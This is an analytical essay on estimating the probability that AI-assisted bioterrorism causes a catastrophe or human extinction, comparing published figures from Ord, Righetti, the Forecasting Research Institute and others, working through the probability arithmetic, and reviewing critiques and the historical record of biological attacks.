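# Estimating the probability that terrorists using AI-enabled biological weapons cause a catastrophe or human extinction

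## What the percentages measure

Bioterrorism is the use of disease-causing organisms or toxins, by people acting outside any government, to kill or frighten people. It has been rare, and the best-known cases are the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 and the failed biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, in the early 1990s. No terrorist has come close to killing 100,000 people this way. People worried about a far deadlier attack before modern AI, but they have worried more since large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language) became good at biology. Several companies that build these models now test them for knowledge that an attacker could misuse.

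Many estimates from people who study the danger lie between 1% and 10%, while other methods give figures many orders of magnitude smaller. Some of these figures may be badly wrong, but they also usually measure different things, so it is worth checking what each one measures before comparing them.

Any such percentage depends on five choices, which are often unstated: how much harm counts, over what period, from which actors, whether accidents count as well as attacks, and whether the number is the total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Changing any one of them can change the number severalfold, so people who agree on the facts can still give very different percentages.

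Public discussion of AI risk is especially imprecise about what its percentages measure. The September 2026 Axios news article *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains the shorthand "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The term also covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe, of which bioterrorism is only one.

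### How much harm

Studies define a catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths, and that number varies enormously. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance of an epidemic and uses a threshold of 10,000 excess deaths within three years, which the 2009 swine flu exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 strong generalist forecasters, uses a threshold of 100,000 deaths. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, a catastrophe had to kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, about 80,000 times Righetti's threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the field, acknowledges that "global catastrophic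 risk" has no single sharp definition.

Any estimate depends heavily on how severe an outcome has to be to count. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the forecasting tournament's median forecasts for engineered pathogens up to 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, gave a 4% chance that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, a 0.8% chance that it would kill 10%, and a 0.01% chance that it would cause extinction, which is 400 times lower than the first figure.

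Extinction is the death of every human being. Survey designers need an exact threshold, so the 2022 tournament counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considers extinction the most obvious way for that to happen, but he also counts a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dystopia. He expressly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity eventually comes out of them.

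The Black Death was a catastrophe without being either of the other two. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts its toll at 20 to 75 million people, about a tenth of everyone then alive. Humanity survived it, and Europe recovered. (It might even fail the tournament's own test for a catastrophe, since the deaths fell over some twenty years and the tournament allows five.)

An existential catastrophe can also leave people alive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild a technological civilisation. So for a given cause and period, the probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of extinction. How much higher it is depends on a judgement about recovery, which is largely outside virologists' expertise. The boundary is also hard to fix. Greaves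 leans towards defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and allows that "large" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. If the term is defined by what actually happens, people living through an event could not be certain that it qualified. Greaves makes this point about a world dictatorship that may or may not be permanent, and it also applies to the survivors of a collapse.

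### One year or a century

An annual probability is the chance of an event in a single year, while a cumulative probability is the chance of at least one such event over a longer period. Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute give annual figures, whereas Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics covers a hundred years. Comparing them requires converting them to the same period.

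The conversion goes by way of the chance that nothing happens. If the probability of an event in any one year is p, the probability of a quiet year is 1 − p. If the years are independent of one another, the probability of n quiet years in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the probability of at least one event:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the annual probability p is 0.3%, the median expert's figure in the 2025 survey, the chance of ten years without an event is 0.997^10, or about 0.97, which leaves a 3% chance of at least one event. Over 75 years, the chance of no event falls to about 0.80, and the cumulative probability rises to 20%. At 1% a year, the cumulative probability is about 10% over ten years and 53% over 75. Multiplying p by the number of years gives a reasonable approximation over short periods but a poor one over long periods. At 1% a year for 75 years, it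 gives 75% instead of 53%. The product is the expected number of events, which exceeds the chance of at least one because more than one event can occur.

Several teams in the 2022 tournament estimated that natural pathogens have historically had about a 0.3% to 0.35% chance each year of killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. From that rate, they calculated a 20–24% chance of such an event by 2100.

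Conversely, a cumulative probability P over n years implies an annual probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), so Ord's 1 in 30 over a century is about 0.03% a year. The survey's annual figure for a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people is 0.3%. Anyone who accepted both numbers, and assumed that both rates stay constant for the century, would have to believe that roughly one in nine human-caused epidemics of that size or larger ends in existential catastrophe. Few people would say so if asked directly. The obvious way to avoid that conclusion is to reject the formula's assumption that the annual rate is constant.

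The formula holds p constant from year to year. If p changes, the cumulative probability is one minus the product of each year's probability of no event. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for a decade and then, because defences improve, 0.1% a year for the next 65 years. The cumulative probability over all 75 years is about 15%, far below the 53% that a constant 1% would give. If the risk instead starts low and rises as technology spreads, applying the initial rate to every year gives an estimate that is too low.

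*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which derives yearly rates from forecasts for 2100, gives an extreme example. A forecaster is certain that a pandemic will occur every year while the present dangerous period lasts and that none will occur afterwards, and is 90% confident in any given year that the period will end. This forecaster would report an annual chance of only 10%. That figure does not describe a steady, mild danger, because the forecaster considers a pandemic certain while the period lasts.

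Independence may fail too. A successful attack could inspire imitators, or it could provoke a crackdown that makes a second one much harder.

Uncertainty about the true annual rate also lowers the cumulative probability, even if the average rate stays the same. Suppose an estimator thinks there is a 90% chance that the annual risk is practically zero and a 10% chance that it is 3%. The average is 0.3% a year, as before, but the cumulative probability over 75 years is about 9% instead of 20%. This is because the risk is concentrated in the 3% case, where there would often be more than one event, and the cumulative probability counts only whether at least one happens. Estimates in this field are roughly this uncertain. Righetti's central figure for the risk before AI reaches certain capabilities is 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval (the range he thinks 90% likely to contain the answer)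 from 0.02% to 1.4%. Extending any annual figure over a century therefore illustrates the scale of the risk more than it forecasts it.

### Who acts, and whether accidents count

Righetti counts only attacks by lone actors, meaning individuals or groups of up to five people whom no organisation or state directs. The definition includes Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs through the post, but excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which gives future AI the most room to increase their chances of success. He leaves organised groups and state programmes for separate analysis.

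Estimates that exclude states may leave out most of the danger. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected non-state actors to carry out 0.038 biological weapons attacks killing over 100,000 people up to 2050, and states to carry out 0.15, about four times as many. Someone who shared their view could give very different figures for "a biological attack" depending on whether the phrase included attacks by governments.

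Accidents are easy to overlook in these estimates because "human-caused" can suggest intent. The 2025 survey asked about a "human-caused" epidemic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey from the same institute by Parry, Williams and colleagues, uses the same phrase, which a footnote defines to include laboratory leaks as well as intentional releases. It also counts any such outbreak that does $1 trillion in damage, whatever the number of deaths. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, a question for public forecasters, also covers accidental and intentional releases, by states or anyone else, and includes outbreaks among animals and plants.

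Reporting one of these numbers as the chance of bioterrorism overstates the forecasters' estimate by however much of the risk they attributed to laboratory accidents and hostile governments. Righetti's figure excludes both, so it can be close to the survey's and still reflect much greater worry about terrorists.

### Total risk and added risk

Total risk is the probability of the event from every cause within the chosen scope, whether or not AI is involved. Added risk is the difference AI makes to that probability. In the 2025 survey, the median expert gave 0.3% for 2028, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A report could accurately describe these answers as a risk of 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or a fivefold increase, but each gives a different impression of the risk.

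The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes something else has happened. An overall forecast would weight it by the probability of that assumption. Here the assumption is that an AI model matches top virologists on the test, and the researchers found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. The experts gave the 0.3% as a forecast for 2028 with no condition attached, so it already includes whatever help they expected attackers to get from AI by then and is not the risk in a world without AI. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.5 therefore gives the effect of one particular advance, and the contribution of AI as a whole could be larger.

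"AI-enabled" can also mean that the attacker used AI at some point. Many future attackers will, just as they will use search engines. If one of them would have succeeded without AI, the attack still counts as AI-enabled in this sense, but AI did not add to the risk. The added risk depends on uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases someone's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they already had.

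The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' view that uplift is hard to measure, and even a credible baseline difficult to set, because biological data are uncertain, settings differ and tacit knowledge (skill that people acquire by practice and struggle to write down) plays a role. Estimating added risk requires two uncertain numbers, the risk with and without the added AI capability, while estimating total risk requires only one. But the two numbers share many of their errors. Righetti estimates that the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI passes certain thresholds. If an estimator multiplies several factors together, any factor that AI doesn't change cancels out of the ratio between the two results. One can therefore be fairly unsure of both percentages but somewhat surer that the second is about seven times the first.

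### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could raise these probabilities in two broad ways. It could let more people do what trained specialists can already do, or it could let the most capable specialists do more than they can now. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) separately examines language models, which make existing information accessible to more people, and specialised AI tools for biological research. The two kinds of system roughly match these two effects, though a good enough language model could also help an expert. The paper concluded that the scientific evidence available at the end of 2024 did not support the concern that AI increases biological risk.

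Wider access mostly affects how often attacks happen. If ten times as many people could carry out a known kind of attack, and the additional people were as likely to try as the others, we would expect roughly ten times as many attacks, but the worst possible outcome would be the same. A higher ceiling means that the worst possible attack is more harmful, which may happen even if the number of people capable of an attack hardly changes. A study of access can therefore find that the chance of 10,000 deaths rises sharply while the chance of extinction stays almost the same.

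Because most of Righetti's analysis concerns access, he suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach the thresholds he describes. The results leave out some of that risk, but his figure for lone actors isn't necessarily too low.

### Six published figures

| Source | Event | Period | Actors | Role of AI | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic killing over 10,000 within three years | One year | Lone actors, attacks only | Before and after AI passes set thresholds | 0.15%, then 1.0% |
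| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 | 2028 | Anyone | No condition; if AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3%; 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster, second survey | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | Anyone, accidents included | Not separated | 0.2% |
| Williams, median superforecaster | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | To 2100 | Anyone | Not separated | 0.8% |
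| Williams, median biorisk expert | Engineered pathogen reduces humanity to under 5,000 | To 2100 | Anyone | Not separated | 1% |
| Ord, as listed by Williams | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | To 2120 | Anyone | Not separated | 3.3% (1 in 30) |

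## Personal estimates of one to ten per cent and the argument behind them

Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is probably the most quoted number in this field. It comes from a table in *The Precipice* and is his own considered judgement rather than the output of a model or survey. He puts the chance for natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, which makes engineered pandemics more than 300 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe.

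### What Ord's number rests on

Some data support the figure for natural pandemics. In a podcast interview, *#72* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord argues that our species could hardly have lasted about 2,000 centuries if natural causes posed much risk of extinction. If the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 2,000 per century, it would be about 37%. Ord concludes that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. He grants that the argument fits modern pandemics less well, because society is now more crowded and connected, though it also has far better medicine.

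This argument does not cover engineered pathogens, because they are too new. Ord instead argues from intent. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only insofar as killing helps them spread. A person building a weapon can aim directly at killing, and Ord says this aim makes the chance so much higher.

He expects little of the risk to come from accidents by scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, because the altered pathogens are not that different from natural ones. Military programmes alarm him more. A cult might want to kill everyone, but it would have far fewer resources than an army. He does not divide the 1 in 30 among these groups, so it does not show how much of the risk comes from terrorists. He also made the estimate before ChatGPT existed, and any allowance it makes for AI is implicit.

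Ord explains more of how he reached his estimate for AI itself. In the same interview, he puts the chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance that we then lose control of our future at 20%, which gives 10%. The book has no such breakdown for its 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics, so readers can't dispute the individual steps behind it.

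The caption to Ord's table warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post by a writer called MichaelA. Applied to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, that gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, or about 1% to 10%, so the familiar range of one to ten per cent also fairly describes Ord's stated uncertainty.

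MichaelA finds a factor of three surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and suspects that even after a decade of thought people may be unsure of the order of magnitude. That seems right for engineered pandemics, where there is so little to measure. MichaelA also points out that a fairly high estimate can be too high by a larger factor than it can be too low. If the estimate is 1 in 30, the true risk could be a hundred times lower, but it cannot be a hundred times higher, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

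In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk on how the risks had changed since his book, Ord repeated his estimate of 1 in 30 and gave no new number. He said he had learned from Covid that health institutions were weaker than he thought, that governments had spent disappointingly little on biodefence afterwards, and that risky research had carried on much as before. But several vaccines had arrived within a year, while experts had expected to wait at least two, and he saw great promise in cleaner indoor air and in sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens. He called the overall picture mixed, with no clear direction.

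He was more definite about language models, which he said would increase the risk from bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. He thought of them as speeding up the existing spread of biotechnology, not as a qualitative change. His unchanged estimate is weak evidence of how large he thought the effect was, because he rounds so coarsely that the published figure might well have stayed the same even if the risk had risen by half. He also gave the talk more than a year before researchers found that an OpenAI model could match top virologists at laboratory troubleshooting.

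### How independent the other estimates are

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reports that many leading effective altruists put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%. Effective altruism is a movement, which Ord helped to start, that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Thorstad is a philosopher and a critic of these estimates. The top of the range matches Ord's figure, although Ord's estimate covers the hundred years to about 2120. The range includes all biological causes and gives no separate share for terrorists or AI.

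A more recent estimate is close to Ord's. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1–3%. He may be more worried than Ord, because extinction is a narrower event than the one Ord estimated and a lifetime is probably shorter than Ord's century.

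These estimates are not independent. Snyder-Beattie and Ord have written together on the background rate of human extinction, and the people whose estimates make up Thorstad's range belong to one movement. MichaelA says that learning Ord's numbers was by itself reason enough to move significantly towards them. It is sensible to defer to someone who has thought about a question for longer, but it means that MichaelA's estimate depends a good deal on Ord's. In the comments on the post, MichaelA adds that if other estimates resemble Ord's, they may confirm his, or people may have anchored on a figure they had already heard.

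People in this group also give personal estimates that differ from their calculations. Snyder-Beattie published a set of risk estimates with Piers Millett, and Thorstad observes that many of them are orders of magnitude below the figures that leading effective altruists give. Someone can consistently hold both views, for example by thinking that calculations from past events miss what future technology will allow. But then the personal estimate rests on that belief about technology, not on the calculations.

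### Recent figures for terrorists and for AI

Few people have published a number for AI-assisted terrorism specifically, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives one in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*. He considers what would happen if companies released open-weight models, which anyone could download and modify, that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks this would raise the chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid, which he says killed around 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". He also expects it to cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average.

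This is an estimate of added risk. Greenblatt compares a world with such releases to one in which no company makes them and the closed models have good safeguards. Righetti's annual figure for lone actors rises by much more, 0.85 percentage points, once AI passes his thresholds. But he counts epidemics that kill 10,000 people, while Greenblatt is referring to tens of millions of deaths.

Greenblatt's 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year, about a third of his total. The rest has to come from the "somewhat more", or from the possibility of far worse pandemics. He does say the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of it. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, says it depends a lot on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and believes experts in the field would give a similar one. The post contains no derivation,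 and one commenter asked for one because 0.1% looked too low.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post about where to direct prevention, divides the risk by actor. It covers catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity and excludes AI systems that act on their own. It attributes about 5% of the risk to well-intentioned scientists, most of it to terrorists and other non-state actors, and the rest to state programmes, mainly because of accidental or unauthorised releases. Combining that division with Snyder-Beattie's 1–3% would put the probability of extinction caused by non-state actors between about 0.5% and 3%. The post warns that its breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics", so this range is no more reliable than the breakdown.

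Estimates near ten per cent are poorly documented, and those in circulation cover more than biological terrorism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The category includes chemical as well as biological weapons, and an event could qualify on damage alone, with hardly any deaths. Twelve per cent over about four years is roughly 3% a year, and at that rate at least one such event would be almost certain within a century. These researchers are evidently estimating something quite different from Ord.

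Estimates of p(doom) are no more useful for this purpose. Axios lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and around 20% for Elon Musk. None of these figures includes a separate estimate for biological risk, and Hinton says that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

A few people do break their figure down. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* assumes that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) arrives by 2070, and puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from it at about 12%. Half of that comes from humans losing control of the AI. The other 6% would have to cover bioterrorism and every other way AI might make existing dangers worse. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, from 2026, multiplies together one writer's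 confidence in each of eleven claims, none of them about terrorists. The same writer's estimate a year earlier was 3.38%. The evidence had apparently changed only modestly, and most of the fivefold increase came from a decision to give less weight to outside opinion.

An estimate for terrorism alone can come close to ten per cent if it includes less severe catastrophes and covers a longer period. If Greenblatt's 0.1% a year stayed constant for a century, the total chance of terrorists causing a pandemic as bad as Covid would be 9.5%. He does not claim this, and he expects the risk to change as AI and defences improve.

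### The shared argument

The people who give these numbers mostly rely on the same line of reasoning, though they rarely write it out in full. It has five premises:

1. The skill needed to start a deadly pandemic is spreading.
2. A few of the people who acquire it would use it.
3. Defences will not keep pace.
4. The danger will last for decades.
5. Some attacks would be severe enough to count as the catastrophe in question.

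The first premise probably has the most support. Ord describes how people with less training and simpler laboratories steadily become able to reproduce the latest techniques, and he thinks language models are advancing this process. The main doubt concerns tacit knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier, partly by citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The example is a fair warning against complacency, but success with explosives is only indirect evidence of what an amateur could do in biology. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* still worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

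The disagreement over the second premise is sharper. Transformer quotes Amodei's fear that if many malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The arithmetic behind this is like converting annual risk to cumulative risk, with people in place of years. If, for illustration, each capable person had a one in ten million chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 0.1% with 10,000 capable people and about 9.5% with a million.

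But the result depends entirely on that individual rate, which nobody knows. David Manheim, founder of a research organisation focused on long-term resilience, says in the article that most people are busy and don't want to commit terrorism. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University adds that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare.

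This record is reassuring about people with PhDs but less so about everybody else, because years of scientific training probably screen out many of the people who would want to commit mass murder, and AI might give some of the ability to people without that training. A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that terrorists could already do a lot of damage by cheap and simple means, but mostly don't. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of would-be bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but thought it hard to rule out a small number of slightly competent attempts. He also worried that one well-publicised incident could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings. That may be enough to produce an annual risk of 0.1%. An existential catastrophe would probably also require somebody who wanted to cause one. Ord's best example of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, but Thorstad thinks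 Ord misdescribes its aims.

People could do more about the third premise than about the others. Ord's account of Covid partly supports it, since scientists learned to make vaccines faster but governments then failed to invest in much else. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* claims that cheap and simple measures, such as protective equipment and air filters, could remove the vast majority of existential biological risk if they were everywhere. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team believes that its defence plan could cut the risk by at least half. So some of the people with high estimates think defences could achieve a lot but doubt that anyone will build them in time. Halving the risk would take Ord's estimate from 1 in 30 to 1 in 60, which is still within the usual range.

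How long the danger lasts depends partly on how well defences develop. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said that the wider period of risk he calls the precipice could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risks or succumb to them. Greenblatt expects that sufficiently advanced biodefence, perhaps developed by much more capable AI, would eventually end the danger. If that happened soon, the period of exposure might be a couple of decades instead of a century. Someone who expects rapid AI progress therefore has reason to estimate a higher annual risk in the near future, but over fewer years.

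The fifth premise separates pandemics from other terrorist attacks. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on an EU country's biological advisory board, commented on Thorstad's essay that an attack by one person would never be more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman replied that this ignores contagion, which can turn a small outbreak into a global one. Kaufman is right that the scale of the attacker's effort doesn't limit the scale of the disaster, but it doesn't follow that amateurs could make a disease worse than any natural one. *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?* argues that near-term misuse poses no existential risk, because making a biological weapon is very hard and making one significantly worse than past diseases is harder still.

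### How five moderate judgements multiply

Suppose someone finds each premise fairly plausible and assigns it a probability. The values below are invented, and each is the probability if everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Judgement about the next hundred years | Invented value | Same values with two cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| The skill spreads well beyond specialists | 80% | 80% |
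| Somebody who has it tries to cause mass death | 60% | 6% |
| Defences fail to keep pace | 50% | 50% |
| The danger lasts long enough for an attempt to succeed | 50% | 50% |
| The attack is severe enough to be an existential catastrophe | 25% | 2.5% |
| Product | 3% | 0.03% |

The first set of values gives roughly Ord's answer, and none of the values looks extreme. The second set differs only on whether anyone would try (second row, 6% instead of 60%) and on how bad a success would be (fifth row, 2.5% instead of 25%), but these changes lower the result by a factor of 100. It is hard to name any evidence that would show the higher value to be better than the lower one in either row.

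Someone who knew nothing about the five premises might give each a probability of 50%, which would make the product 1 in 32, or about 3%. There is no reason to think that Ord reached his number this way, but such a figure can come from ignorance as well as from knowledge. More generally, if all five answers lie between 20% and 80%, as answers to hard questions tend to, the product must lie between 0.03% and 33%, so the form of the argument rules out very small results before anyone has looked at the evidence.

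Thorstad makes a related complaint that people in this field seldom appreciate how small a probability can be, and he mentions one in ten billion as a possibility. To reach that figure with these five premises, one would have to assign 1% to each. That seems far too low for at least the first, so the argument gives some reason to reject the very smallest numbers. It is much less useful for choosing between 3% and 0.03%.

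Removing the last row from the table raises the first product to 12%. Using the same invented values, this is the chance of a successful attack of any severity. Two people who agree on every other row could therefore report 3% and 12% because they have different events in mind.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad looked in Ord's chapter for an argument that leads to 1 in 30 and says he didn't find one. He starts with laboratory accidents. Ord describes research that made a flu virus more transmissible, lists several escapes, and concludes that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like that of 1918. Thorstad answers that nobody gives a repeat of 1918 a 1 in 30 chance of permanently ending civilisation. A thousand-page report commissioned by the US government on the same kind of research modelled nothing worse than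 80 million deaths. All of this seems correct, but it barely weakens Ord's estimate, because he had already said he expects little of the risk to come from such accidents.

The objection about states weakens Ord's estimate more. Ord suggests that deterrence might push a government to build a weapon that threatens all of humanity. Thorstad objects that one sentence is not enough to support such a large claim, especially when governments already have nuclear weapons, which deter an enemy with much less danger to their owner. He adds that Ord reports the frightening size of the Soviet biological programme but leaves out how far it fell short of its military aims. No one who replied to Thorstad's essay supplied the missing argument. If the case for the states' share of the 1 in 30 is weak, either the total should be lower or terrorists and cults must account for more of it, and Ord considers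 them much less well equipped than states.

Ord ends his discussion of terrorists by asking what happens when the circle of people able to create a global pandemic grows wide enough to include a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad replies that questions are not arguments, and that Ord needs to show that biotechnology will give such groups the means. He cites researchers who find little empirical support for fears about amateur biology. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, objects that Ord is talking about a whole century, and that studies of what amateurs can do in 2023 are weak evidence about 2085, from which we have no evidence yet. Byrnes is right that present-day studies can't settle the matter. But as Vasco Grilo answers, vaccines and protective equipment will improve over the same decades, so time doesn't favour only the attacker. Grilo still finds the step to 3% ad hoc and opaque.

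A defender of Ord could also say that a detailed case exists but that publishing it could help an attacker. Thorstad does report having trouble getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is. The worry about information hazards is legitimate, and it explains why a published argument might be vague. But it doesn't make the argument stronger for readers who haven't seen the details, because they can't tell whether the unpublished case is strong or weak. It also doesn't explain why Ord didn't give a rough probability for each broad stage, as he did for AI. Doing so would have revealed nothing about methods.

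Defenders can also argue that existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, so a pandemic would not have to kill everyone to count. This answers critics who rely on how rarely disease has wiped out a mammal species. It is a weaker answer to Thorstad, who accepts the wider definition and asks for an argument that a pandemic could cause a collapse without recovery. Ord's own historical evidence suggests otherwise, since he notes that the great plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they struck, and that civilisation there faltered and then recovered.

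Thorstad's appeal to experts is weaker. He says that most of them are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, and later called this uncontroversial. One commenter checked the evidence in an earlier part of his series and found two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four. Another, JWS, pointed out that Thorstad had cited the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament but left out the biorisk experts. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell from 0.1% to 0.01% as they deliberated, while the experts' rose from 0.7% to 1%. Extinction is a narrower event than existential catastrophe, so an expert median of 1% for extinction doesn't show deep scepticism about Ord's 3.3% for existential catastrophe. It isn't strong support for Ord either, because about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, as Grilo notes.

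So the claim of an expert consensus against Ord fails, but critics are still right that his published reasons don't lead to 1 in 30. That criticism is compatible with a wide range of true risks. Thorstad says only that estimates of 1.0–3.3% are "a bit too high", and the essay offers no figure to replace them. The same evidence could have led a careful person to 1 in 300, which would still be a serious danger but would fit less well with Ord's larger thesis. *Critical Review of The Precipice* points out that the size of the number is essential to Ord's view that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk.

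## What past terrorism implies about future attacks

History offers an alternative to personal judgement, but no terrorist has ever set off an epidemic, let alone one that killed 100,000 people. One method is to count the years without such an attack and calculate which annual probabilities are consistent with that record, but this rules out very little. Another is to study smaller attacks, which are plentiful, measure how quickly they become rarer as they become deadlier, and extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. This second method can give almost any answer, including some of the smallest probabilities published on the subject.

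### The record of biological attacks

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses historical data from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The assessment lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, and 24 biocrimes (crimes with a private motive, such as revenge) between 1990 and 2015. Other counts range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Many of these incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. The biocrimes killed one more person.

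Very few groups have wanted to kill enough people to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name three that did but lacked the means: Aum Shinrikyo; the Gaia Liberation Front, an environmental group that argued for human extinction; and R.I.S.E., which hoped to protect nature by destroying most of humanity.

The same paper also finds 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used biological weapons or may have done so. That is a rate of about 20% a year, which the paper halves because many of the cases fell within rare wars between great powers. One Japanese attack in China started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Estimators therefore have at least one deadly epidemic to work from, but only if they count attacks by states.

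### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo probably came closer than any other terrorist group to having the money, people and motive at the same time. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to help bring about the apocalypse. After the cult failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine for causing earthquakes.

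Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme caused no known deaths, and a lack of money was not the reason. The cult ran businesses, took over its followers' property, and could afford laboratories and university-trained scientists. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed thirteen people and injured thousands, but it used a nerve gas rather than a biological agent.

How the cult was run explains much of its failure. Asahara and a small circle around him decided what to pursue, secrecy cut the scientists off from outsiders who might have corrected them, and the cult valued devotion over competence. Its pursuit of an earthquake machine suggests that few members could tell Asahara an idea was bad.

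Aum's failure is evidence that money, scientists and intent are not enough, though it is harder to say how far this generalises. A better-run group might have got further, but the beliefs that make people want to kill millions may also make them bad at running a laboratory. If so, fewer groups are both capable and murderous than one would expect from counting each kind separately. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* similarly argues that a terrorist attack could threaten humanity only if several rare political, technological and other circumstances coincided. However, Aum is a single case from the 1990s, and AI might supply some of the expertise that its scientists lacked.

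### Hard to do, or rarely wanted

Biological attacks may be rare because they are so hard that people who want to carry them out fail or give up, or because hardly anyone wants to. The record fits both explanations, but they have very different implications for the risk from AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that there has been one capable attempt per century. If 100 people per century want to make an attempt but only one is able to, a technology that made all of them able would multiply the number of capable attempts by 100. If only two people want to and one is already able to, the same technology would only double the number.

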